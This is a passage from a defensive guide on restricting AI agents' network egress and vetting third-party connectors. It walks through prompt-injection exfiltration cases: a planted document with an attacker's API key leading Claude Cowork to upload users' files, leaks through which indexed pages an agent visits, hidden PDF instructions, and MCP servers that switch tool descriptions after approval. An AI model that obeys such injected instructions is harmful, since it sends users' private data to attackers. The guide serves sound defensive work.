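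The per-role lists belonged to the planned Kubernetes system, so Maiti's results from the running fleet don't show how well those lists work. The running fleet used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, but none of the lists includes a Bedrock address. If the new system keeps using Bedrock, the lists will block its agents from reaching their model. A recording of real traffic would reveal this kind of omission.

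### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved host

A clear example of a leak through an approved host involves Anthropic's API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the flaw in October 2025, when it affected the claude.ai chat product. Claude could run code in a sandbox, and the default network setting permitted connections to a short list of hosts. The list was described as being for package managers, but its first entry was api.anthropic.com.

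Johann Rehberger, who found the flaw, realised that an API key determines which account a request acts on. He planted instructions and his own API key in a document, then had a test user ask Claude to summarise it. Claude copied the user's last conversation into a file and uploaded it to Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for later use. Because the upload used Rehberger's key, the file appeared in his account. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and an attacker could make several. Claude refused many versions of the instructions, apparently because the key was visible, but Rehberger found one that worked.

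Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within an hour, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later, the company confirmed that such flaws were in scope and said it had closed the report because of a process error. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The flaw had not been fixed when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack on Cowork. The test user gave Cowork a folder of property files and uploaded a document that posed as a "skill", a set of instructions for a type of task. The document contained hidden instructions for Claude to upload the largest file it could find, using the attacker's key. Claude sent a loan estimate containing financial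 figures and parts of social security numbers, without having to ask for approval. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the stolen document. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5 to upload customer records in a different scenario.

The virtual machine blocked almost every other domain, but the proxy allowed this request because its destination, api.anthropic.com, was on the allowlist. The proxy didn't check API keys, and the key in this request belonged to a stranger. The entry had to stay on the allowlist because Cowork can't work without the API.

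Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine to decrypt traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something, because that traffic would come from outside the virtual machine and bypass its filter.

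Anthropic couldn't make the same check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks like any other API customer's. The information that it came from a Cowork session is available only inside the virtual machine. The drawback is that the proxy runs on the same machine as the code it restricts, so the two need to be well separated.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination filter. Permitting api.anthropic.com had unintentionally permitted uploads to any Anthropic account. An operator can apply this by writing each entry as a sentence, such as "Read and update this repository with our token", so that someone can review the decision. An entry that lists only "github.com" leaves out most of what the agent can do there.

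Customers can't always remove the broadest entries. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* explains that the firewall for its Copilot agent always permits the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub. Customers depend on the vendor to limit what the agent can do with such hosts.

### Where a request identifies the recipient

The best way to narrow an entry depends on which part of the request determines who receives the data.

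| Part of the request | Example | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | A customer's own storage address or virtual machine | An exact host instead of a wildcard |
| Path | A code repository, a web form or a Slack webhook | A path rule |
| Credential | An API key for a model service | Account binding |
| Body | The repository named in a GraphQL query | A gateway that builds the request itself, or no access |

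A proxy needs TLS interception to check anything except the host name.

### Exact hosts and ports

PromptArmor advises operators to permit the one cloud address they need instead of a wildcard that covers the provider's other customers. The only drawback is that a project that uses several addresses needs extra entries. For storage services that accept the customer's name in either the host or the path, the operator should permit only the address with the name in the host.

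Wildcards are even more dangerous when the proxy attaches credentials. Anthropic's documentation for cloud sessions of Claude Code describes "network secrets", keys that a proxy adds to requests for chosen hosts, which can include wildcards. If outsiders can register addresses under a wildcard, a hijacked agent could contact an attacker's server there, and the proxy would send it the key. Adding a secret also gives the agent access to its hosts, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them, so anyone reviewing the allowlist should review the secrets too.

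An entry should specify the port as well as the host. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) presents a system in which a separate program, the broker, makes every network request for the agent and identifies each endpoint by host and port. When the stricter network checks were turned off, test attacks reached both an internal administration service on another port of a permitted host and an endpoint that should have required approval.

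None of this separates customers who share a host, as they do on api.github.com.

### Paths

A path rule can limit an agent to one organisation's repositories on a code host. Zhao (2026) explains in *Aegis OS* that tying a GitHub token to GitHub's domain isn't enough, because a hijacked agent could use the organisation's own token to post private code as a public gist, a snippet that anyone can read. Zhao's proxy therefore also ties the token to methods and paths. In the paper's example, the agent can use the token to read and write under /repos/acme/ and to read its own user record, but the proxy refuses a request to create a gist.

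The proxy has to simplify each path before comparing it with the rule. Otherwise, a path that starts in the permitted folder can lead outside it. Zhao's system does this. Zhao ran 80 attacks against it, including misuse of a permitted domain, and none succeeded. This is encouraging, but Zhao designed both the system and the attacks, so it is only weak evidence that the system would stop attacks Zhao didn't anticipate.

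Path rules work badly for services that receive every request at the same path. GraphQL, a query language that GitHub and many other services support, puts the details in the body of the request. Anthropic's GitHub proxy for cloud sessions rejects all GraphQL requests, according to the same documentation. For GitHub's ordinary API, it permits only requests about repositories attached to the session. As a result, some familiar GitHub commands fail, and sessions can't use features available only through GraphQL.

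The proxy also no longer does everything in Anthropic's earlier description. It rejects branch deletions but doesn't limit which branches the agent can push to, so customers have to set that limit on GitHub.

An agent can still leak data through a permitted path if what it posts there is public. For example, anyone can read the comments on issues in the organisation's repository if the repository is public, so an agent with permission to comment can publish a secret there.

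### Read-only methods

Codex has an option to permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which is a simple way to reduce the risk of a broad allowlist. The restriction stops an agent from publishing a package or creating a gist, since both need a method that submits data.

Allowing only GET requests doesn't stop every submission. PromptArmor notes that Google Forms can accept answers through a GET request, with the data in the address. Even a server that ignores the extra data will usually log the address, which exposes the data to anyone who can read the log. GET requests are therefore safest on hosts where outsiders can't receive submissions or see the logs, which is another reason to avoid wildcards for cloud addresses.

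The restriction also blocks some harmless reading. Git normally uses POST even to download a repository over HTTPS, and GraphQL queries and most requests to a model use it too. An operator who sets one rule for all hosts will soon need exceptions, so it is better to set the allowed methods for each entry if the proxy supports this. *AgentBouncer* (2026) goes further and evaluates each request by its method, URL and body.

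### Account binding

Account binding, which checks that a request uses the organisation's own account or token, is the most direct defence against the Files API attack. A proxy can reject any other credential, as Anthropic's proxy does, or replace whatever credential the agent supplied with the right one.

Keeping credentials away from the agent doesn't by itself stop the agent from using an attacker's. In Maiti's planned design, a helper container holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests. But Kubernetes sets network policies for a whole group of containers, so the agent's container and the helper share one policy. Unless another rule stops it, a hijacked agent can bypass the helper and contact api.anthropic.com directly with a key that an attacker supplied. This exposes the data even though the operator's own keys are safe. To prevent it, the operator has to make the helper the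 agent's only route to the network and have it refuse other credentials.

Zhao's path rules have a similar limit as described, because they are attached to the organisation's token. An attacker's token needs its own check.

Account binding doesn't help with services that accept anonymous submissions, since there is no credential to check. It also doesn't stop an agent from sharing data with outsiders through the organisation's own account. The agent could change a document's sharing settings or message a stranger. On Telegram, for example, an outsider can start a chat with the organisation's bot, so the operator has to restrict which chats are permitted as well as which bot token.

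### Tenant restrictions

Microsoft, Google and Slack each support tenant restrictions, which let a business customer limit the accounts or workspaces its users can sign in to. The organisation's proxy adds a header identifying the permitted accounts or workspaces, and the service refuses other sign-ins. The organisation doesn't have to work out which account each request belongs to, which is useful for services with many hosts and complicated sign-in procedures.

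Companies developed these controls mainly to keep employees, who sign in through a browser, from using personal accounts at work. With an agent, an injected instruction can supply a key or token that the attacker obtained elsewhere, and a restriction that applies only at sign-in won't stop a request with an existing token. Microsoft's original version had this weakness, and a later version adds protection against outside tokens for some of its services. The controls may also not cover public forms and anonymous uploads.

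The operator should test a tenant restriction with an outside account, with an outside API key, and with no credentials. The agent must not be able to add or change the tenant restriction header, so the proxy should overwrite any copy that arrives with a request.

### Volume and content

Limits on volume reduce how much an agent can send to a permitted host. The helper container in Maiti's design limits the rate and size of requests. If a proxy permits 60 requests a minute of up to 10 kB each, the agent can send at most 600 kB a minute, so it would need 50 minutes to send the 30 MB that the Files API accepted in one upload. That delay helps only if someone is monitoring the agent and can notice the transfer. A limit on the total sent during each task is stronger than a rate limit, because the agent can't get around it by waiting.

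No practical limit on how much data an agent can send will protect a password, because a password fits in one small request. Model endpoints are also hard to limit, since an agent may legitimately send a model hundreds of pages of text.

Proxies can scan for secrets instead. Commey's broker searches the body, address and headers of each request for the formats of common keys and tokens. In Commey's tests, eight of nine network attacks succeeded against a plain list of permitted hosts and tools. The broker blocked six of the nine and held one for human review. The other two succeeded by hiding a secret inside traffic to a permitted endpoint. Commey included them to show that a scanner searching for known patterns can't recognise a secret the agent has disguised. Private text with no fixed format, such as a contract or a medical note, is even harder to recognise.

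Zhao's scanner also inspects request bodies only up to 64 KiB, so an operator who relies on such a scanner should refuse larger requests wherever the task permits. Scanning helps against accidental leaks and clumsy attacks, but it can't make a shared service safe by itself.

### What happened to allowlists in web browsers

Web developers ran into the problem of overly broad entries long before AI agents. Content Security Policy (CSP) lets a website tell browsers which hosts may supply scripts for its pages. If an attacker adds a link to a malicious script on an unlisted host, the browser should refuse to load it. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) tested how well this worked in practice and found 26,011 distinct policies in a Google index of about 100 billion pages.

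An attacker could bypass 94.72% of the policies, but this figure includes policies with other mistakes, such as permitting any script written directly into the page. Looking at the allowlists alone, 75.81% of all policies listed at least one host that an attacker could use to run a script, as did 41.65% of the 2,437 stricter policies without the most obvious mistakes.

The listed hosts were mostly legitimate. Some had a function that returned a script containing text chosen by the requester, and others hosted a popular programming library that could run commands hidden in a page. These features were harmless until a policy allowed everything on the host. Of the 15 hosts that websites listed most often, 14 had such a feature, although two were exploitable only together with another permissive setting.

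Longer lists were much less safe than very short ones. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. Fixing the ten hosts most useful to an attacker would hardly have helped. Those ten were enough to bypass 68% of policies, but an attacker could still have bypassed 66% through other hosts.

Path rules didn't solve the problem either. For privacy reasons, browsers stop enforcing the path after a redirect, so an attacker could use a redirect on one listed host to load a script from a forbidden path on another listed host. An egress proxy that decrypts and checks every request doesn't have this weakness.

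Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing host lists with nonces. A nonce is a random value that the website generates for each page and attaches to its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts with the right value, which an attacker can't guess. They also proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which lets a trusted script load other scripts that don't have nonces. Google had already tried both approaches on a mapping application. Its allowlist needed five major changes in 2015 and grew to 15 long paths, at least one of which was still unsafe. After Google switched to nonces, the policy had needed no further changes by the time of the paper.

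Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy*, used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 prominent domains over time. They found that some host lists looked secure but contained an expired or misspelled domain, which an attacker could register to bypass the list. Operators of agents can make the same mistakes, so they should check the spelling and registration of each entry before approving it.

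The session token in Anthropic's fix for Cowork resembles a nonce, because the proxy requires proof that an attacker can't supply. But unlike an injected script, which has no valid nonce, a hijacked agent can make requests with the organisation's valid token. An agent's token therefore needs tight limits on what it can do.

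## Agents that must browse the open web

Narrow allowlist entries work when someone can name the agent's destinations in advance, but a research agent finds its destinations as it goes. If a user asks it to compare heat pumps, nobody knows beforehand which manufacturers, test laboratories and owners' forums it will need. A short list would block sites the agent needs, while a list long enough for most jobs would include many sites where an attacker can collect data. The default browser allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. Willison describes how PromptArmor used that entry to demonstrate the theft of cloud credentials.

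Research agents often have access to private data too. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, its research models search the public web by default and can draw on uploaded files, Dropbox and Gmail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack email that posed as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting and told the recipient's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a new employee process, a request so broad that following a link from an email appears to be part of the task.

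### OpenAI's case against lists of trusted sites

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why it isn't enough to let an agent open links only to well-known websites. The first is that a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. Tenable (2025) found that an earlier check in ChatGPT always accepted bing.com links, including ones that forwarded visitors to other sites. A proxy that checks every connection can handle redirects, so the second reason is stronger. People use far more sites than a list of popular ones can cover, so a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, and users would learn to click through them.

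### Fetching only public addresses

OpenAI's alternative is to approve exact addresses instead of whole sites. This is meant to stop an attacker from getting private data by having the agent write it into an address. The attacker doesn't know the data yet, so the agent has to compose such an address during the conversation.

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that finds and records public web pages. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it has already recorded an exact address, that address existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the conversation's secrets.

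Before the agent loads a page or image, ChatGPT looks for the address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the agent loads it automatically. If not, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. This also happens with harmless pages that the crawler hasn't reached, so the method will sometimes interrupt work on new or obscure sources.

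OpenAI promises only that its check prevents quiet leaks through the URL itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or injected instructions. The check also doesn't cover data that an agent types into a form or sends through a connector.

*Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, who also wrote OpenAI's post, describes the method in more detail. Rehberger, who reported this type of leak to OpenAI in 2023, reviews the paper in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He considers the method a significant improvement but points out that it protects only products whose developers adopt it. ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps, for example, once lacked an earlier version of the check. As he understands it, once an address appears in a user's own message, ChatGPT accepts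 it for the rest of the chat. If so, a user who pastes in a stranger's text may be approving any links in it.

### What the choice of page reveals

Rehberger mainly objects that an agent can leak data without putting any in a URL. If an attacker owns several indexed pages and decides in advance what a visit to each one means, the attacker can learn information from which page the agent visits. Spânu and Shadwell acknowledge this weakness in their paper.

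Each visit to one of N pages conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is about 5 bits for 36 pages and 10 bits for 1,024. A nine-digit identity number contains about 30 bits, so leaking it would take only six visits with 36 pages, or three with 1,024. Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already.

This technique has defeated weaker rules in two products. ChatGPT used to open links only in the exact form it received them, which stopped it from adding data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that an attacker could still put a set of prepared links in an email and learn private data from which ones ChatGPT opened. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025.

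Claude's tool for fetching web pages had a similar gap. It could open addresses that the user had entered, addresses from a web search, and links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul used a site full of such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of past chats. In response, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation that predates this change, the tool can also open addresses that appear in the results of a developer's own tools. If one of those tools reads email, strangers can supply addresses by sending an email.

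A public index is a stronger defence than either of these rules because the attacker's pages must be in the index before the attack. To strengthen it further, Rehberger suggests that the service could either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and answer repeated requests from the copy, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either way, the attacker's server would receive only one visit per page, so an attacker with 36 pages could learn at most about 140 bits in a session, even if the visits arrived in order. That is enough for most passwords but far too little for a document.

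An attacker can encode more data in each visit to a site with more pages, so it also makes sense to limit the number of visits. Ten visits to a site with 1,000 pages can reveal at most about 100 bits. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum number of fetches per request, although its documentation lists no default limit.

### Asking the user what may leave

When an address isn't in the index, a person or a system has to decide whether the agent may open it. OpenAI says its mechanism, Safe Url, detects when information from the conversation would go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and both searches and page visits in deep research.

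Showing users the data a link would send is better than asking whether they trust the site, because they can judge whether the site needs that data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to a car-search page for London, which reveals where the user lives. The user may be happy to share that. A long string of characters is much harder to judge, because it might be an ordinary page identifier or a disguised password.

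Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. An agent that relies on such sites will produce many prompts, and people are poor at spotting the dangerous one. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly harmful command. For research tasks, the better default is therefore to block the request and look for another source, since the same fact is often available elsewhere. Confirmation makes more sense when the user wants to send something, such as a booking or an application.

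### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode stops the agent from contacting live websites and lets it read only cached copies of web pages. OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside the company's network. This should also close the leak that Rehberger describes, because the agent's choice of page never reaches the attacker's server.

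The restriction makes ChatGPT considerably less useful. Cached pages may be out of date or missing. Lockdown Mode also turns off deep research and agent mode, and ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis. OpenAI recommends it for people with unusual security needs, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

Apps connected to ChatGPT are the main remaining risk. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks apps from accessing outside services live or making changes when doing so would conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* advises them to avoid untrusted apps, and to avoid write actions even in trusted apps unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. Posting a comment on a public page, for example, would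 fail that test. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, which needs its own settings. It also doesn't prevent an injected instruction in a cached page from distorting ChatGPT's answer.

Willison (2026) approves of the design because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement, which an attacker could manipulate. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. That seems right, because the default check still lets the agent make live requests to any indexed page.

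### Site limits for each task in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser uses something closer to an allowlist, but creates a new list for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins. An origin is the combination of protocol, host and port that browsers use to tell websites apart. The agent can only read from origins in the read-only set, but can also click and type on those in the read-writable set. If a user asks the agent to shop for a recipe's ingredients, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. A hijacked agent could pass data from the recipe site to the shop, but couldn't open the user's email or send anything to a site outside the read-writable set.

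The agent can't add an origin by itself, because a separate gating function that doesn't see web content decides whether a proposed site is relevant to the task. An attacker therefore can't use a web page to instruct the gating function directly, but the agent that proposes the site may already be following the attacker's instructions. When the agent's model writes an address itself, Chrome also applies a fixed rule, similar to OpenAI's, that permits only known public addresses.

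The first version tracked only the read-writable set. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a newer account from Google, Berschadski (2026) says that Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, without distinguishing between reading and acting. Berschadski adds that Chrome requires a person's approval before high-stakes actions such as submitting a payment or sending a mass email.

Limits on whole sites don't help when an attacker and the user share a site. A hijacked agent on a shopping site could copy the user's account details into a public comment there. *Prismata* (2026) describes a system that applies limits within a page. A separate model receives only the user's task and selects the kinds of content the agent needs. If the task is to cancel a subscription, the system removes reviews, advertisements and other outside content before the agent reads the page.

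### Keeping private data away from the browser

A more thorough solution is to keep private data away from the agent that reads the open web. An operator can do this with two agents. A research agent browses freely but has no access to private files, connectors or stored memories. It writes a report for a second agent, which has the private data and a short allowlist. If the report contains injected instructions, the second agent may follow them, but it can send data only to the destinations on its list.

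An agent's memory is an easily overlooked source of private data. Paul's attack on Claude needed no files or connectors because Claude's memory already included where the user lived and worked.

The research question can also leak data, so the user should write it, or the second agent should write it before opening any private files. Otherwise a question such as "Which firms might buy our Leeds factory?" could reveal an unannounced sale to a search provider. Willison describes an attack on Notion, a workspace application, that used hidden text in a PDF to instruct the agent to put a client list into a web search. The search tool accepted web addresses as queries, which let the attacker collect the list. Willison suggests no longer accepting web addresses there. Embrace the Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* warns that data can also leak from one connected tool to another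 during a single research run.

Using two agents is awkward for tasks that move private data between websites, such as filling in a form from an account page. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the data inside one browser agent. Website operators label each part of a page to show whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. The main model receives placeholders in place of untrusted or confidential text, and a second model with no tools can process the hidden text. Software outside both models tracks the labels and asks the user before letting untrusted text influence an action in the user's account or sending confidential data to a site that isn't permitted to receive it.

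The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They let the attacker dictate the output of any model that had read untrusted content, so the results didn't depend on the model's own resistance. No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that requires approval when data moves between sites but doesn't control movement within a site. SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

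The perfect score depends on correct labels, which the researchers supplied for every element of their test sites. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any unlabelled content as trustworthy and public. If a shop's developers forget to label its customer reviews, an attacker can write instructions in a review and the main model will read them. Until websites adopt these labels, using two separate agents is more practical.

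### Choosing between a list, URL checking and separation

If someone can name the destinations before the task starts, a fixed allowlist is the best choice, even for an agent that uses a browser. For example, an agent that collects invoices from six suppliers needs access only to those suppliers' sites.

URL checking suits an agent that has to find its own sources, only reads them, and can't access anything that would do serious harm if a few words of it leaked. Most operators don't have a crawler, so they will need a product with this check built in. They should also confirm that the check covers images, search queries and links in the agent's answers.

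Separating web research from private data is worth the inconvenience when even a short leak would be serious, as with passwords, medical records or an unannounced merger. It is also safer when the agent can submit forms or send messages, since URL checking doesn't cover those. The research agent can still use URL checking, and the agent with the private data should have a fixed allowlist. If cached pages are recent enough for the task, the research agent doesn't need live web access.

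## Vetting and supervising trusted third parties

Even when an agent with private data has a very short allowlist, each entry extends trust to an organisation and its suppliers. Suppose a support agent is allowed to contact only a ticketing service. The service probably rents servers from a cloud provider, and it may send ticket text to another company's language model for summaries. The operator's proxy doesn't cover these later transfers, so the operator has to find out about them before approving the service.

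### What a third party does for the agent

A third party may receive the agent's data, supply code that the agent runs, or supply text that the agent reads. Each role needs a different check, and many third parties need more than one.

The model provider usually receives more data than anyone else. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), this data can include retrieved documents and tool results even when the agent runs on the operator's own machine. The operator needs to know how long the provider keeps the data, who can read it and who else gets a copy. Most of the evidence is in contracts and audit reports.

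Data may also reach recipients the operator did not intend. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that software connected to several MCP servers may expose information meant for one server to another.

Suppliers of code include package maintainers and developers of connectors and skills that run on the operator's machines. The operator can find out who published this code, read it, pin its version and run it in a sandbox. The name alone isn't enough to identify it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that attackers publish malicious tools under the names of legitimate tools or similar names. The NSA adds that some MCP software looks up tools by name in public registries and may load an attacker's tool in place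 of an internal one with the same name.

Text is the hardest to check because the supplier often didn't write it. A ticketing service returns whatever its users type, including tickets from strangers. Anthropic points out that an audit of a connector doesn't cover the data it returns. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a project description containing injected instructions. Pinning versions, verifying signatures and reading source code help against malicious code, but they don't help when the malicious instructions are in the returned text.

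The operator can scan each tool result before the model reads it, and limit what the agent can do afterwards. Anthropic prefers to scan results as they arrive, despite the delay, because once a poisoned result has led an agent to leak data, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request. A small, fast model can do the scanning, but it will miss some attacks, so limits on the agent's actions matter more. For example, an agent that can only read a database can't damage it, whatever instructions a tool result contains.

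The model also reads a connector's description of its own tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that agents choose tools more often when their descriptions are persuasive, and recommends a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

### Local and remote tools

Anthropic distinguishes between local tools, which run on the operator's machine, and remote tools, which run on someone else's. Operators can read a local tool's code and pin its version, so it stays the same until they update it. A remote tool can change at any time after approval, so a decision made at installation may no longer apply. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory and advises treating all others as untrusted and testing them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm.

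A test like this can't show how the tool will behave later. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation but switched to a harmful one after its second use, which led the agent's software to expose WhatsApp messages. A short trial could easily have ended before the switch.

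Security organisations disagree about whether local or remote MCP servers are safer. The NSA recommends that organisations run MCP servers locally where possible and give the servers' code their strictest review. It also warns that many popular servers are no longer actively maintained. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, argues that a remote server is generally safer if the customer trusts the organisation running it. Many local servers are open-source projects maintained by strangers, and customers who routinely install updates will also install a malicious one. Unit 42 would allow such a server only if the customer analyses its code again at every update.

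The main advantage of a local tool is that its code can be reviewed, so an organisation without the staff to review each update is usually better off with a remote connector run by the service itself. GitHub, for example, already holds the customer's repositories, so using its own connector doesn't give another company access to them. Using a stranger's local connector to GitHub does add another party, and that connector may also have access to the user's files. A team that can review code gains a lot from a pinned local copy, especially when the alternative is a remote server run by a small company that would otherwise have no access to the data.

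An operator who pins a local connector still has to vet the service behind it. If the connector passes requests to a ticketing service, that service can change what it stores or returns while the connector stays the same.

### Ownership and a record of effects

OpenAI's guide recommends that every tool, connector and skill have a clear owner and a known origin. The organisation should keep an inventory of those it has approved, listing the expected effect of each and which agents may use it. The best owner is usually someone who needs the connector for their work and has the authority to turn it off. A security team can advise the owner, but it may not know whether the support department still uses a particular function.

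The record should list each function separately. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the organisation and administering the service carry different risks, even though one connector may offer all of them. For each function, the owner should write down what data leaves, who receives it and whether anyone can undo the result.

The guide also has a useful measure for comparing connectors, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A connector that drafts refunds for a manager to approve has a much smaller maximum effect than one that pays them, even if both use the same endpoint.

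Connectors also need to be reviewed together, because one may give an agent private data and another may let it send that data out. OpenAI recommends treating tests of such combinations as first-class security tests. The agent's owner should run these tests, because the owner of one connector may not know which others the agent has.

OpenAI suggests asking a supplier for its threat models and past security audits to learn about its own practices. These are more informative than a questionnaire, but the customer should check their scope and date. An audit of a company's main product may not cover an MCP server the company launched last month.

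### Contract terms

OpenAI's guide doesn't cover retention periods or terms for subcontractors, so the operator has to settle these with the supplier. The longer the supplier keeps data, the more an attacker can steal from it. If an agent sends 200 tickets a day, a supplier that deletes each ticket after 30 days holds about 6,000 at a time, while one that keeps them for a year holds 73,000. The contract should cover logs, backups and attachments as well as the main database, since a copy in a log is just as useful to a thief. It should also state whether the supplier may train models on the data.

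The operator needs a list of the subcontractors that receive the data and what each one does with it. It also needs notice before the supplier adds another, which is useful only if the operator can object or leave. The supplier should accept the same limits on retention and use for its subcontractors, because otherwise a subcontractor could keep a copy indefinitely after the supplier deletes its own.

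The contract should require the third party to report security incidents promptly, with enough detail for the customer to work out which data and credentials each incident affected. Requiring notice of new connector functions also helps, although the customer shouldn't depend on receiving it.

A small customer often can't change a large supplier's standard terms, but it can still choose a plan with shorter retention, turn off optional features that share data, or send less data. Removing names and account numbers from a ticket before sending it is more reliable than relying on the supplier's promise to delete them afterwards.

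### Short-lived and narrow credentials

OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived or shared credentials such as API keys and passwords. Instead, a trusted service should issue a short-lived token for each task, restricted to the resource the task needs. The token should also be valid for only one service, so a supplier that receives it can't use it elsewhere. The service holding the data should check every request itself, because a valid token shows that the agent may connect but not that each action is part of its task.

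Operators can't assume a connector supports any of this. The NSA notes that authorisation is optional in MCP and that the core specification doesn't require tokens to expire or change. The owner should therefore ask how long a token lasts, whether the customer can revoke it, and how quickly revocation takes effect.

Checking permissions only once is also risky. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a scenario in which an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to a support-ticket agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then use account-management functions, because the agent relies on permission decisions it stored earlier. The agents are also poorly separated, so the attacker can move on to those that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on each request would have blocked the attacker's use of account-management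 functions, and separate credentials for the billing agents would have made them much harder to reach.

### An internal mirror for packages

An internal mirror is a server in the organisation's own network that stores approved copies of outside packages. The agent's allowlist then contains the mirror instead of the public registries. When someone needs a new package, the process works like this:

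1. The mirror, which has its own connection to the public registry, downloads the requested version.
2. A reviewer or an automated check confirms the publisher and the spelling of the name, and looks for known vulnerabilities and suspicious code.
3. The mirror stores the approved file with its hash.
4. The agent installs the file from the mirror, and the installation fails if the hash doesn't match the one in the project's lock file, which lists the exact version of every package.

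A mirror's protection comes mostly from checking releases before copying them, and a mirror that automatically copies every new release will copy malicious ones too. Holding new releases back for about a week gives other people time to discover problems, but it also delays security fixes, so the owner needs a quick way to approve urgent updates.

Partial pinning is easy to mistake for full pinning. *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, by the developer Will Velida, describes the safeguards in Biotrackr, a health-tracking application. The project specifies exact versions of its packages, and a lock file can extend this to the packages those depend on. Velida also describes the application's container images as pinned, but the setting names only version 10.0 of Microsoft's .NET software. Microsoft can publish a new image under that label, and the next build will use it. Specifying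 the image by its hash prevents this.

The same approach works for connectors and skills. The NSA suggests enrolling approved MCP servers in an internal registry, which gives staff one place to find them. OpenAI prefers skills that the organisation owns and whose reviewers and dependencies are known over skills downloaded from uncurated collections. It adds that scanning a skill for malicious content doesn't replace knowing where it came from.

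### Holding back new functions

An update may give a read-only connector a function for writing or sending data. OpenAI recommends blocking newly exposed functions until the responsible owner has reviewed them. Many systems don't block them by default. According to the NSA, an MCP server that a user already trusts can often change what it does or which data it accesses without needing new approval.

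A gateway between the agent and its connectors can enforce the review. When the owner approves a connector, the gateway stores the name, description and input format of each tool. At every later connection, it compares these with what the server offers and refuses any tool that is new or changed. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* presents a similar open-source wrapper, which records a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval for updates. The first version still needs a proper review, because the wrapper will keep accepting a bad configuration once it is recorded.

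The reviewer should also check changes in wording, since a sentence added to a tool's description can contain an injected instruction even if the function hasn't changed. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A prompt that contains only "the ticketing connector has an update" encourages people to approve the update because they recognize the name.

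Comparing tool descriptions can't detect a change in what a remote server does. The supplier could start forwarding every search to a new subcontractor without changing the tool's name or description. Contract terms and regular reviews give the customer some chance of learning about this, but the only dependable way to limit exposure is to send the connector less data.

### Switching a supplier off

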